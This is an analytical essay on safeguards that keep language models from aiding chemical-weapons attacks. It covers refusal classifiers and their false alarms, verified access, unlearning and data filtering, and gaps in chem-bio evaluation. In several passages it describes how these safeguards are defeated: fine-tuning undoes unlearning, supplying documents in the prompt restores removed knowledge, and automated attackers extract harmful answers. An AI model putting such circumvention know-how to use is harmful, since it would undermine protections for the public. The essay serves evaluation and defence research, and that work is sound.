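Catching every malicious query would barely change this, because it would add only a tenth of a true alarm. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless query in 100,000. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a false alarm rate of around 0.5% for one existing system, Constitutional Classifiers. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

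The false alarms would also fall mostly on people who ask about chemistry. If 1% of the million queries were about chemistry and these drew all 1,000 false alarms, the classifier would flag one chemistry question in ten. Chemistry students could find the chatbot unreliable even though the developer truthfully reported an error rate of 0.1%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. With about 100 false alarms for each true one, refusing every flagged query is worthwhile only if stopping one malicious query prevents more than 100 times the harm that one wrongful refusal causes. Even when the harm could be a chemical attack, a refusal helps only to the extent that it makes the attack less likely. That reduction might be large enough for a specialised fact that the attacker can't find elsewhere, but it is close to zero for advice on recrystallisation, which is in every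 manual.

A developer needs better evidence to take stronger action against a flagged user. If it reported every flagged user to the police, about 99 of every 100 people reported would be innocent. A sensible compromise might be to refuse some flagged queries, send a few to human reviewers and only log the rest.

A second classifier with the same error rates would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to one if its mistakes were independent of the first's. They probably wouldn't be, because both classifiers would read the same text and have trouble with the same ambiguous questions. Reducing false alarms substantially would require information that isn't in the question, such as who is asking.

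### Judging the user instead of the question

Wybitul proposes basing access to sensitive knowledge on who the user is. A developer would work with specialists to sort subjects into categories by risk. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, moderately risky subjects would require proof of identity, and the riskiest would require a professional qualification, such as a biosafety certificate. When an answer fell into a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials before releasing it. Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user.

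A developer could train separate models and give the one that has restricted knowledge only to verified users, but maintaining many versions would be expensive. Using a classifier to check each answer from a single model would be easier, but the classifier would still make errors. Wybitul also suggests storing restricted knowledge in separate parts of the model. This idea is untested and relies on unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model.

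Wybitul argues that verification leaves no legitimate user worse off if developers apply it only to requests they would otherwise refuse, because those users could either accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are. Safety need not suffer if the check stops nearly all attackers. If 60% of the people behind the 1,000 false alarms can pass the check, and 5% of the people behind the 9.9 true alarms can, wrongful refusals fall from 1,000 to 400, while malicious queries that get an answer rise from 0.1 to about 0.6. That may be a good trade, but the numbers depend on who the attackers are. The trained chemists in Aum Shinrikyo would probably have passed a check on their qualifications.

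Developers had begun to use versions of this approach by 2026. OpenAI restricts access to its life-science model GPT-Rosalind, and Wang and colleagues attribute the model's low refusal rate to this restriction and its relaxed safeguards. GPT-Rosalind refused at most 2% of SynthRefusal's benign targets and 16% to 19% of the controlled ones, while GPT-5.5 refused 78% to 85% of the controlled ones. The lower refusal rate suits researchers who study controlled drugs for medical reasons. But much of the protection then depends on who gets an account, so the developer has to keep checking who is using the model.

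Anthropic has judged users by their behaviour. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists over work that could support biological weapons development. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic couldn't determine whether their intentions were benign, but acted because they combined sensitive research with attempts to hide where they were and what the work was for. Leong adds that the company restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. This approach is the reverse of verified access, because everyone starts with full access and loses it for suspicious conduct.

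Weapons inspectors similarly look at quantities and customers as well as chemicals. Concealment is evidence that a single question about purification could never provide. It is imperfect, though, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service may hide their location simply to use the model. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions in case publicity damaged legitimate research.

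Verification mainly disadvantages people who have a good reason to ask but can't prove it. A first-year student has no professional certificate. A secondary school teacher may have a chemistry degree but no affiliation with a laboratory, and a retired or self-employed chemist may have decades of experience but no current employer. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries don't issue the relevant certificates and suggests manual approval for researchers there. Manual approval would be slower, and someone would have to decide what evidence to accept.

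Verification also links a person's name to their questions. A leak could reveal a company's research plans or a student's interest in poisons, and a government could demand the records. Some people would stop asking legitimate questions about safety for fear of looking suspicious. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and methods of analysing usage that protect individuals, but investigators could trace misuse only if the developer kept some link between accounts and identities.

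Universities could help by vouching for enrolled students, much as American export rules exempt what an institution teaches in its own courses. A student would get access through her chemistry course and lose it when she left. This would not help people outside universities, and an institution that vouches for thousands of students knows little about most of them.

Wybitul's argument that verification would add little friction is based on biology. He estimates that requiring it for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. Chemistry is harder to divide, because a general operation such as purification belongs to no particular dangerous subject. Leaving purification in the open category lets an attacker ask about it without credentials, but restricting it means every first-year student will need credentials to ask why the aspirin they made is off-white.

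## Can the dangerous knowledge be removed and the chemistry kept?

A developer who can't tell students from attackers could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. If Retort lacked that knowledge, its developer could let it answer everyone, and someone who retrained it to stop refusing would gain little. The developer could filter the relevant text out of the training data, or use unlearning to disrupt the knowledge after training.

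Either attempt also tests whether the knowledge is separable. If scores on hazardous chemistry fall and scores on ordinary chemistry hold, the two kinds of knowledge are at least partly separate in the model. If both scores fall, they may depend on the same knowledge, or the method may have been too crude, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

### How unlearning works

The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. RMU scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, so that later layers can't use them, and is meant to leave all others unchanged.

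The developer first collects a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should keep. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers that the question writers had used. The developer then trains a copy of the model on both sets. Let $M_0(x)$ be the original model's activations for a text $x$ at one layer, and $M(x)$ the copy's. For forget texts $x_f$, training reduces the average of

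$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \lVert M(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction chosen at the start and $c$ is a large number. This pushes the activations towards a value that is meaningless to the later layers. For retain texts $x_r$, training reduces the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

which keeps the copy's activations close to the original's. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where a larger $\alpha$ protects more ordinary knowledge and allows less forgetting.

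An early version, called CUT, pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject instead of in a random direction. It lowered the model Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, removing 89% of the points the model had above guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues left chemistry out because of the likely cost to general ability, and the two terms of the loss show why that was reasonable. Suppose the forget set includes a weapons paper with a paragraph on recrystallisation, and the retain set includes the aspirin manual. If both paragraphs reach a layer as nearly the same input, the layer can't give them different outputs. With equally many examples of each, the output $m$ that minimises the loss is

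$$m = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\,m_0}{1+\alpha}$$

where $m_0$ is the original output. If $\alpha$ is 1, the result lies halfway between the two targets, and the model gets worse at recrystallisation for everyone. If $\alpha$ is 99, the output moves 1% of the way and the model forgets almost nothing.

Li and colleagues had a similar problem in the subjects they did try, biology and computer security. They collected retain texts in both subjects, which would best protect neighbouring knowledge, but the method worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles because closely related text could teach the model the unlearned material again.

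It is also uncertain how much knowledge unlearning actually removes. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the altered models' activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that at most a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing unlearning methods. Such quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge had remained in the model in a form the model couldn't use.

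### A test that included chemistry

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used *SoSBENCH*, their benchmark of 3,000 harmful requests (500 in each of six sciences), to test two models before and after RMU. A language model judges whether each response breaks a safety policy. The table gives the share of responses that broke the policy, along with each model's MMLU score.

| Model | Chemistry | Biology | MMLU |
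|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75.0% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 77.8% | 87.0% | 57.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.0% | 79.2% | 68.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 65.8% | 57.2% | 67.1% |

Unlearning had no clear effect in chemistry. With 500 requests, the margin of error on a change is five to six points if the two runs are independent, so the small rise and the small fall could both be due to chance. In biology, Mixtral's rate fell by 22 points.

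The test can't show that chemistry resists unlearning. Jiang and colleagues describe the unlearned content as covering biology, chemistry and "cybernetics", but Li and colleagues built forget sets only for biology and computer security. If Jiang and colleagues relied on those sets, nobody had tried to remove the chemistry, and the result shows only that removing biology doesn't also remove chemistry.

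The chemistry requests concern explosive and highly flammable substances, not chemical weapons. Jiang and colleagues chose the substances from a fire-safety standard. The judge counts any direct compliance as a violation, even when the answer is only partly correct. If a model answered the requests after all its chemistry knowledge had been removed, it would score as badly as it did before the removal, so a test of removal has to check whether the answers are correct.

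### Filtering the training data

A model doesn't need to unlearn dangerous text that was kept out of its training data. Chemists considered a related idea before this kind of filtering became common for language models. In *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, written partly in response to the experiment in which MegaSyn proposed nerve agents, Campbell, Herington and White (2023) looked at programs that predict a molecule's properties. They suggested adding random errors to the sensitive part of a dataset, such as the entries for very toxic compounds, and sharing the rest unchanged. Errors in the recorded property made predictions for sensitive compounds scatter, and errors in the description of the molecule also made them systematically wrong. Leaving those compounds out often made the predictions bad enough, but gave no control over how well a program could extrapolate to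 them.

The language-model experiment most closely related to chemical weapons comes from Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score each training document for harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered documents.

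The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because it removes 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and on prose and code, didn't fall significantly. This is the best evidence so far that a filter can separate hazardous text from ordinary science, but the unfiltered model was too weak for a strong test. After correcting for guessing, it answered about 12% of the questions correctly, and the filtered model about 8%. Chen and colleagues give no separate score for hazardous chemistry, so the fall may have come mostly from biology.

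They also found that an overly strict filter did most of its damage to chemistry and biology, so setting the threshold mainly means deciding how much ordinary science to give up. Even a good classifier had trouble separating hazardous material from ordinary science. The one that did best on a trial set of artificial documents, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on everything. When the team used it to double-check the small model's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised the hazardous score. The artificial documents were answers to either WMDP questions or school and university science questions, and were probably easier to tell apart than real documents.

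O'Brien and colleagues filtered only for biology, but tested the filtered models much harder. They made a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the keywords. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker filter sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which cleared some of them. The unfiltered model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but no worse on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could resist.

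Developers already use such filters. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered an open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

A keyword filter is likely to work less well in chemistry than in biology. Documents about a dangerous virus usually name it or its relatives, but most of what a chemical attacker has to learn is in documents that never mention a weapon. A filter that looked for the names of warfare agents would remove treaty commentaries, histories of the First World War and guidance on treating poisoned patients, but keep manuals that explain purification techniques such as recrystallisation. If the developer added purification terms to the list, the filter would also remove ordinary teaching material, such as instructions for making aspirin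 in a practical class.

### Methods that start from the overlap

Some methods from 2026 allow for the overlap between hazardous and ordinary knowledge. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose one called Token Inoculation in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They place a special marker before each hazardous sentence in the training text, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The developer never gives the public the marker, so ordinary users get refusals.

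On WMDP's biology questions, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the score from random guessing because refusals count as wrong. On a set of MMLU questions in biology, virology and non-scientific subjects, it fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. A version that Lee and colleagues trained to refuse without showing it the hazardous answers fell to 47.9% on the same set. They also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs.

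If that holds in chemistry, removing knowledge may make a model worse at recognising what it should refuse, because it can hardly tell that a question is dangerous if it doesn't know what the answer could be used for. But a marked model still has all the knowledge, so the method suits only developers who keep their weights private. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options, the marked model also refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, along with 88% of the hazardous questions.

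The same experiment gives a reason to distrust a low score after unlearning. Models treated with RMU rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but 13.8% of their answers to hazardous questions still contained something that at least one of three judging models rated as usable. The figure was 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45% for the untreated model.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect harmless neighbours by geometry. The method records the activations $h$ that harmless questions produce and finds the main directions in which they lie, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. It then adds a correction $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights $W$ only after filtering those directions out:

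$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\mathsf T})$$

If $h$ lies entirely within the protected directions, then $(I - VV^{\mathsf T})h = 0$ and the layer's output doesn't change. In the last quarter of the layers, the harmless questions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, so most dimensions could still be changed.

Room for changes is not enough, however, because the hazardous knowledge may depend on the same 8%, and the results suggest that much of it does. Qwen3.5-4B went from complying with 17.9% of hazardous requests to 1.5%, and it still responded to every harmless one. But its score on WMDP's computer security questions barely changed, so it had become less likely to comply without losing much of the knowledge. Granite-4.2-3B's hazardous knowledge score did fall, but its general knowledge fell too.

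The next table compares the experiments that measured knowledge. For each score, it shows what share of the points above guessing the model lost. It leaves out Token Inoculation, which withholds knowledge instead of removing it.

| Experiment | Hazardous subject | Hazardous knowledge lost | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CUT on Zephyr-7B | Biology | 89% | 4% |
| Li and colleagues, CUT on Yi-34B | Biology | 88% | 8% |
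| Lee and colleagues, RMU on Qwen2.5-14B | Biology | All | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues, filtering | Mixed, not reported separately | 33% | No significant loss |
| Ronchetti, Qwen3.5-4B | Computer security | 5% | 2% |
| Ronchetti, Granite-4.2-3B | Computer security | 77% | 73% |

Biology looks fairly separable from general knowledge, but none of the experiments reports a result for hazardous chemistry alone. Lee and colleagues name chemistry as a typical dual-use field, but they tested biology and computer security. Ronchetti names it too, but that paper's knowledge test covered only computer security.

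### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

A capable model may be able to work out facts that a developer removed from its training data. Suppose a developer deletes every document that mentions aspirin breaking down in hot water. Aspirin belongs to a large family of compounds called esters, and water slowly splits most of them. A model that has learned this and can identify aspirin as an ester from its structure will work out the deleted fact. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete the chemistry of esters, which students learn at school.

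Chemists can't reliably calculate a melting point from a structure, so they measure it, and a model that wasn't trained on the figure for aspirin could only give a rough estimate. Removal should therefore work better on knowledge found by experiment than on knowledge that follows from general principles. Knowledge of some of the specialised difficulties in making a particular product probably comes from experiment, which is encouraging because ordinary courses don't teach it.

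Deleting facts may become less effective as models improve. Suppose a deleted fact can be worked out in four steps of ordinary reasoning. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time recovers the fact in about 66% of attempts ($0.9^4$), and one that gets each step right 97% of the time recovers it in about 89%. The second model would score higher on a test of hazardous knowledge without having read any hazardous text. Judging by SynthBench, current models are poor at predicting whether an untried reaction will work, though part of that weakness comes from missing data.

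A model can also look up information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. They partly prevented this with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts the activations that harmful text produces. But an attacker who combined further training with documents supplied in the prompt defeated every defence they tested.

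Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is much less useful if the model can search the web. It still has some value, because the attacker has to find the right document, and a developer who hosts the model can monitor or block searches. Nobody can do that when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can add any document. Much of the chemistry literature is in public libraries. Even with that knowledge removed, a model could explain the right page to a novice who had found it, and that explanation may be most of the uplift.

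### Damage that a broad test can miss

Developers usually check for side effects with a broad exam, which can hide severe damage to one subject. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and only about 300 of them are on chemistry. If unlearning reduced a model from 70% on those questions to guessing, its overall score would fall by

$$45 \times \frac{300}{14{,}042} \approx 1 \text{ point}$$

Jiang and colleagues found roughly this drop in both of their models. The models probably hadn't lost all their chemistry knowledge, since they still responded to chemistry requests, but the MMLU scores alone can't rule that out.

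Li and colleagues' models lost introductory virology and computer security in this way but kept college biology. If chemistry followed the same pattern, models would keep general chemistry but lose toxicology, chemical safety and perhaps organic synthesis. Pharmacists, poison centres and plant engineers would notice these losses before anyone testing the models with a general exam. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users the unaltered model, but that again requires verifying those users.

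Ronchetti's harmless questions don't show whether the chemistry was kept either, because the 100% success rate means only that the model responded instead of refusing. A model that could no longer explain correctly how to purify aspirin would still pass if it gave a false explanation.

### What a convincing chemistry experiment would measure

The central measurement would be the difference between two falls. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the scores on hazardous chemistry questions before and after removal, and $O_0$ and $O_1$ the scores on matched ordinary questions. Then

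$$D = (H_0 - H_1) - (O_0 - O_1)$$

If the hazardous score fell from 75% to 35% and the ordinary one from 75% to 70%, $D$ would be 35 points and the two kinds of knowledge would be largely separate. If the ordinary score instead fell to 38%, $D$ would be 3 points, and the developer would mostly have removed chemistry. Defence specialists would have to do better than other chemists on the hazardous questions. Otherwise, even removing all the threat knowledge would leave the hazardous score high.

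The testers would also need ordinary questions from each neighbouring branch, including purification, analysis, toxicology and process safety, and would report each branch's score separately. To have an 80% chance of noticing a small loss, such as a fall in score from 80% to 77%, they would need about 2,800 questions per branch if the two scores were independent. Asking both models the same questions would reduce that number, but WMDP-Chem's 20 questions on purification would still be far too few. Some questions should be open-ended, so that experts could check whether wrong answers still contained something useful.

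Testers can check whether the knowledge comes back by training the model further on ordinary chemistry alone. If an unlearned model regains its score on hazardous questions, the knowledge may have been hidden, or the model may have rebuilt it from principles. If a filtered model's score also rises, rebuilding is the more likely explanation, because that model has no hidden knowledge to recover, provided that the filter caught all the relevant text. The testers should repeat this with models of several sizes, since a larger one may rebuild more. They should also give each model a search tool to see how much the removal still matters when the model can look things up.

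The forget set for such an experiment would itself be dangerous, because it would gather the most hazardous texts in one place. Li and colleagues release their biological forget set only to people who register. A team could avoid this problem at first by practicing on aspirin. It would try to remove everything specific to aspirin, then test whether the model could still explain how to make other painkillers and esters, how to purify an unnamed solid, and why a melting point is low. It would also test whether the model could work out the deleted facts. The result would show how cleanly current methods can remove knowledge of one product while keeping the rest of chemistry, though not whether threat knowledge is separable. The team could publish everything, including the forget set.

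## Should chemistry be evaluated apart from biology?

None of the unlearning and filtering experiments reported a separate result for hazardous chemistry, and safety testing in general has a similar gap. AI developers usually group chemical and biological weapons together, often as "chem-bio", and most of the detailed tests in that category come from biologists. Scale AI's DualChem, by contrast, covers chemistry alone.

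### What a biology test leaves out

Unlike chemicals, living things multiply. Baker's yeast that doubles every two hours grows about a millionfold in 40 hours ($2^{20}$) if it has enough sugar, whereas a student who wants to make a million times her usual batch of aspirin needs two tonnes of salicylic acid. A contagious pathogen can also keep spreading after its release, while a chemical only disperses. The amount made and released therefore limits the harm a chemical can do, although some chemicals are harmful in tiny amounts. This makes scale-up a much larger part of the chemical threat pathway, and a test about growing and modifying microbes would not cover scale-up problems such as heat flow in a large vessel.

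Biological tests can often start from a list of pathogens, strains and toxins. A list works less well in chemistry, where the risk from a molecule depends on its quantity, its physical form, how people are exposed to it and what it is used for. Chemists can also make an enormous number of unlisted compounds. Protein designers can to some extent do the same with proteins, so this difference between the fields may shrink.

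People write questions about what they know, so if nearly everyone on a chem-bio team is a biologist, the team will probably write good questions about cell cultures and few about choosing a reaction or scaling it up. The chemical part of the evaluation may then cover mostly the chemistry that biologists use.

These arguments lead to a proposal to test capabilities instead of knowledge of listed substances. A list-based test might cover facts about 500 dangerous chemicals. A capability-based test would measure whether a model can plan a preparation, choose starting materials, diagnose a failed reaction, improve a yield and adapt a method to a larger scale. For aspirin, a list question would be whether acetic anhydride is corrosive. A capability question would be what to check if the yield fell from 73% to 50% when the batch grew from two grams to two kilograms. A model can answer the list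 question from memory, but one that answers the capability question well could probably also help with compounds that aren't on any list.

However, the proposal increases the overlap with teaching. The name of a dangerous substance is one of the few things that distinguish a threat question from coursework, and a question about scaling up aspirin production could appear on a chemical engineering exam. Testers would therefore need matched ordinary questions for every capability. Testing five capabilities with 100 questions of each kind per capability would take 1,000 questions, and the difference between two scores of around 70% would still have a margin of error of about 13 points.

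### The case for keeping them together

The strongest reason to give chemistry less attention than biology is that its worst case is smaller. Iraq's 1988 chemical attack on the town of Halabja, the deadliest on a civilian population, killed several thousand people. COVID-19 has killed more than seven million by official counts, and a deliberately released pathogen could in principle be worse. If a biological attack would kill a thousand times as many people as a chemical attack, the chemical attack would have to be a thousand times as likely for the expected harm to be equal.

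Attackers have used chemicals more often than pathogens, but probably not often enough to close a gap that large. The argument for prioritizing biology is weaker as a guide to what to test next. Even if biology is the higher priority overall, a developer that already has four tests of biological knowledge may learn little from a fifth and a good deal from its first serious test of chemical skill.

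Evaluating chemistry and biology together also saves effort. Both fields use purification, microscopy and mass spectrometry, and both kinds of attacker would have to obtain materials and avoid the police. The same software can run tests in either subject. Gupta and colleagues used the same eight-stage threat pathway for chemical and biological weapons. They still recruited separately for the two, because a course in toxicology or chemical engineering qualified someone for the chemical part, and one in genetics or microbiology for the biological part. Their design suggests that the two evaluations can share a structure while recruiting different people.

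Toxins are the hardest case for separation. Gupta and colleagues count poisons that come from living things as biological, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lists saxitoxin, the shellfish poison, in Schedule 1. Reflection AI includes toxins in its definitions of both biological and chemical harm. Toxins don't replicate, so they would count as chemicals under the main argument for separating the fields, even though producing them may require a biologist's skills. If two teams divided the work without agreeing on who would cover toxins, each might leave them to the other.

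### How developers define their thresholds

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has promised to consider or add safeguards. In 2023, OpenAI had one category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and the rules Anthropic adopted in 2024 used the same grouping, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both companies have since separated chemical and biological weapons from nuclear and radiological ones, but not from each other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a single "Biological and Chemical" category. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still groups all four kinds together.

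| Developer | Weapons covered | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, known weapons with catastrophic potential | Could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the work on a biological one without people |
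| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

AI developers often change the wording of their safety frameworks. Anthropic used to define CB-2 as help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, though it seems to set a higher threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

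If a threshold covers either chemical or biological weapons, good evidence from biology alone can show that a model has crossed it, but showing that a model hasn't crossed it takes good evidence from both fields. If a developer tests biology thoroughly and chemistry lightly, readers can trust its positive findings much more than its negative ones.

Anthropic's 2026 findings cover chemistry and biology together. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its specific advice could save even experts substantial time. gentic.news reports that in the later system card for the Mythos and Fable 5 models, Anthropic found CB-1 met and CB-2 not met. It also argues that gaps in measurement bias such findings towards "not crossed". Any such bias would be stronger in the field with fewer tests. Neither finding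 shows what Anthropic would have concluded from chemistry alone.

OpenAI's chemical evidence is also thin in places. Two of the tests in its 2026 system cards, TroubleshootingBench and Bio-Probe, draw on biologists' work.

Severity thresholds can exclude much of chemistry without mentioning it. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. CB-1 requires catastrophic potential. Gupta and colleagues set a lower threshold of 100 casualties for all four kinds of weapon. A model that helped someone injure 50 people with a chemical would fall below all three, although most people would want its developer to know about it.

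Another objection applies differently to the two fields. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company's lower threshold doesn't specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. One person who succeeds with a contagious pathogen could cause a disaster, while the total harm from chemicals depends more on how many people succeed and how much each makes. A single percentage would therefore be too lenient for biology or too strict for chemistry.

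### What a combined score hides

Models can score very differently in chemistry and biology. Reflection AI's own conversation tests include 100 conversations on biological weapons and 100 on chemical weapons, and a language model judges whether the tested model refused each harmful request or redirected it to something safe. Twelve of the 13 models did so more often in chemistry. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 48% in chemistry and 24% in biology, a difference that an average of 36% would hide. The chemical requests may simply have been more blatant, but evaluators would need to see both scores to know there was a difference to explain. Amazon's uplift study also found different results by domain.

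The choice also affects students. Suppose a developer finds that a model gives dangerous help with viruses, and the developer's joint threshold triggers stricter filters for chemistry too. The student with off-white aspirin might then get a refusal because of what the model can do in virology. That may be a reasonable precaution if nobody has tested the model's chemistry. If someone has, and found little cause for concern, the developer has no reason to restrict her chemistry questions because of the virology result.

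Separate scores for chemistry and biology are therefore worth having, even if the two still share thresholds. Producing them takes some expert time and a second set of questions, and doesn't commit anyone to treating the two dangers as equal.

### Two ratings for the same model

Reflection AI did report the fields separately for Beam, its model with openly published weights, and rated it "Limited" in both. Under the company's rules, this means that the model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material growth in threats, compared with similar open models. The evidence behind the two ratings is very uneven:

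| Evidence | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Four tests with 503 questions, in editions from 2025 and 2026 | WMDP-Chem, with 408 questions, public since 2024 |
| Comparison with people | Expert score for every knowledge test | None |
| Chance to reason first | Yes, at the highest effort setting | No, the model's first choice of letter counts |
| Tasks with software tools | Two, with ten DNA sequences each | None |
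| Specialised refusal test | 542 prompts, including 144 harmless ones | None |
| People using the model | 20 novices, half with Beam | None |
| General conversation tests and automated attacks | Yes | Yes |

All four biology tests came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that keeps issuing new editions. Reflection AI had no equivalent supplier for chemistry.

Biology results would have been a poor guide to the chemistry results. Beam led the 13 models on the pathogen test but scored 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, near the bottom of the range. GLM-5.3 had the highest chemistry score (78.2%) but came just below Beam on a test of advanced biology problems. The tests' different formats explain some of this. WMDP-Chem required the models to choose a letter without working anything out, so Beam's score may understate how well it can solve a chemistry problem when it has time to reason.

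Reflection AI acknowledges that WMDP-Chem is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that it doesn't measure whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could combine its knowledge in a task with many steps. The company therefore gives the usual caution about high scores. But readers of a reassuring rating also need to know that a modest score doesn't prove a model couldn't help make a weapon.

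The company acknowledges weaknesses in its biological evidence as well. The trial with 20 people had no statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work, and the tasks with ten DNA sequences are too small to generalise from. But a reader can check whether several imperfect biological measurements agree, which isn't possible for the chemical rating because it has only one measurement of capability.

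That measurement supports part of Reflection AI's conclusion. Beam scored almost 16 points below the best open model, and the margin of error on its score is about five points, so Beam probably adds little chemical knowledge to what people can already download. The company also concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP-Chem can't establish this, because its writers removed sensitive questions and so it doesn't test whether a model can answer them.

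The chemical rating is also based on tests of the model's willingness to help. In the company's conversation tests, Beam refused or redirected 86.2% of harmful chemical requests and 83.3% of biological ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts in each scenario to get harmful information. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios.

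Even this evidence is only partly about chemical weapons. Reflection AI reports 50 chemical scenarios, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150, of which 35 concern explosives and 30 concern illicit drugs. By that breakdown, 43% of the tasks were not about chemical weapons. Explosives and drugs are real dangers that chemists know about, but a model could do well on those tasks and badly on chemical weapons, and the total would hide the difference. A separate chemical category can therefore be too broad, as can one that combines chemistry with biology.

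Anyone can retrain an open model to refuse less, so Beam's underlying chemical ability matters more than its refusals. Reflection AI has the least evidence about that ability.

### How much to publish

Readers can criticise the Beam ratings because Reflection AI published so much about them. Many developers give less detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, is an attempt to fix this. Its writers, several of them from SecureBio and METR, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

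- which threat a test is relevant to, and what score would be worrying or reassuring;
- how many questions there are, who wrote them and how the marking works;
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards and instructions;
- how well it did, and how uncertain the result is;
- how people did on the same test, or why there is no human score;
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

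A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. All the information has to be in the report itself. A developer who leaves out a human baseline gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's creators published one elsewhere.

Under one criterion, developers should state what a score can rule in or rule out. In the standard's hypothetical example, a score under 60% on a laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, and a higher score means more testing is needed. The hypothetical developer registered this rule with an outside party before running the test. Reflection AI reports the number and format of its chemistry questions and how they were marked, but it gives no such rule, so readers can't tell what chemistry score would have changed the rating. It also doesn't include a sample chemistry question or explain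 why there is no human score.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Gupta and colleagues cite the standard's finding that no report met every criterion. The reports came out before the standard, so their writers weren't ignoring it, but the gaps still made the models harder to judge.

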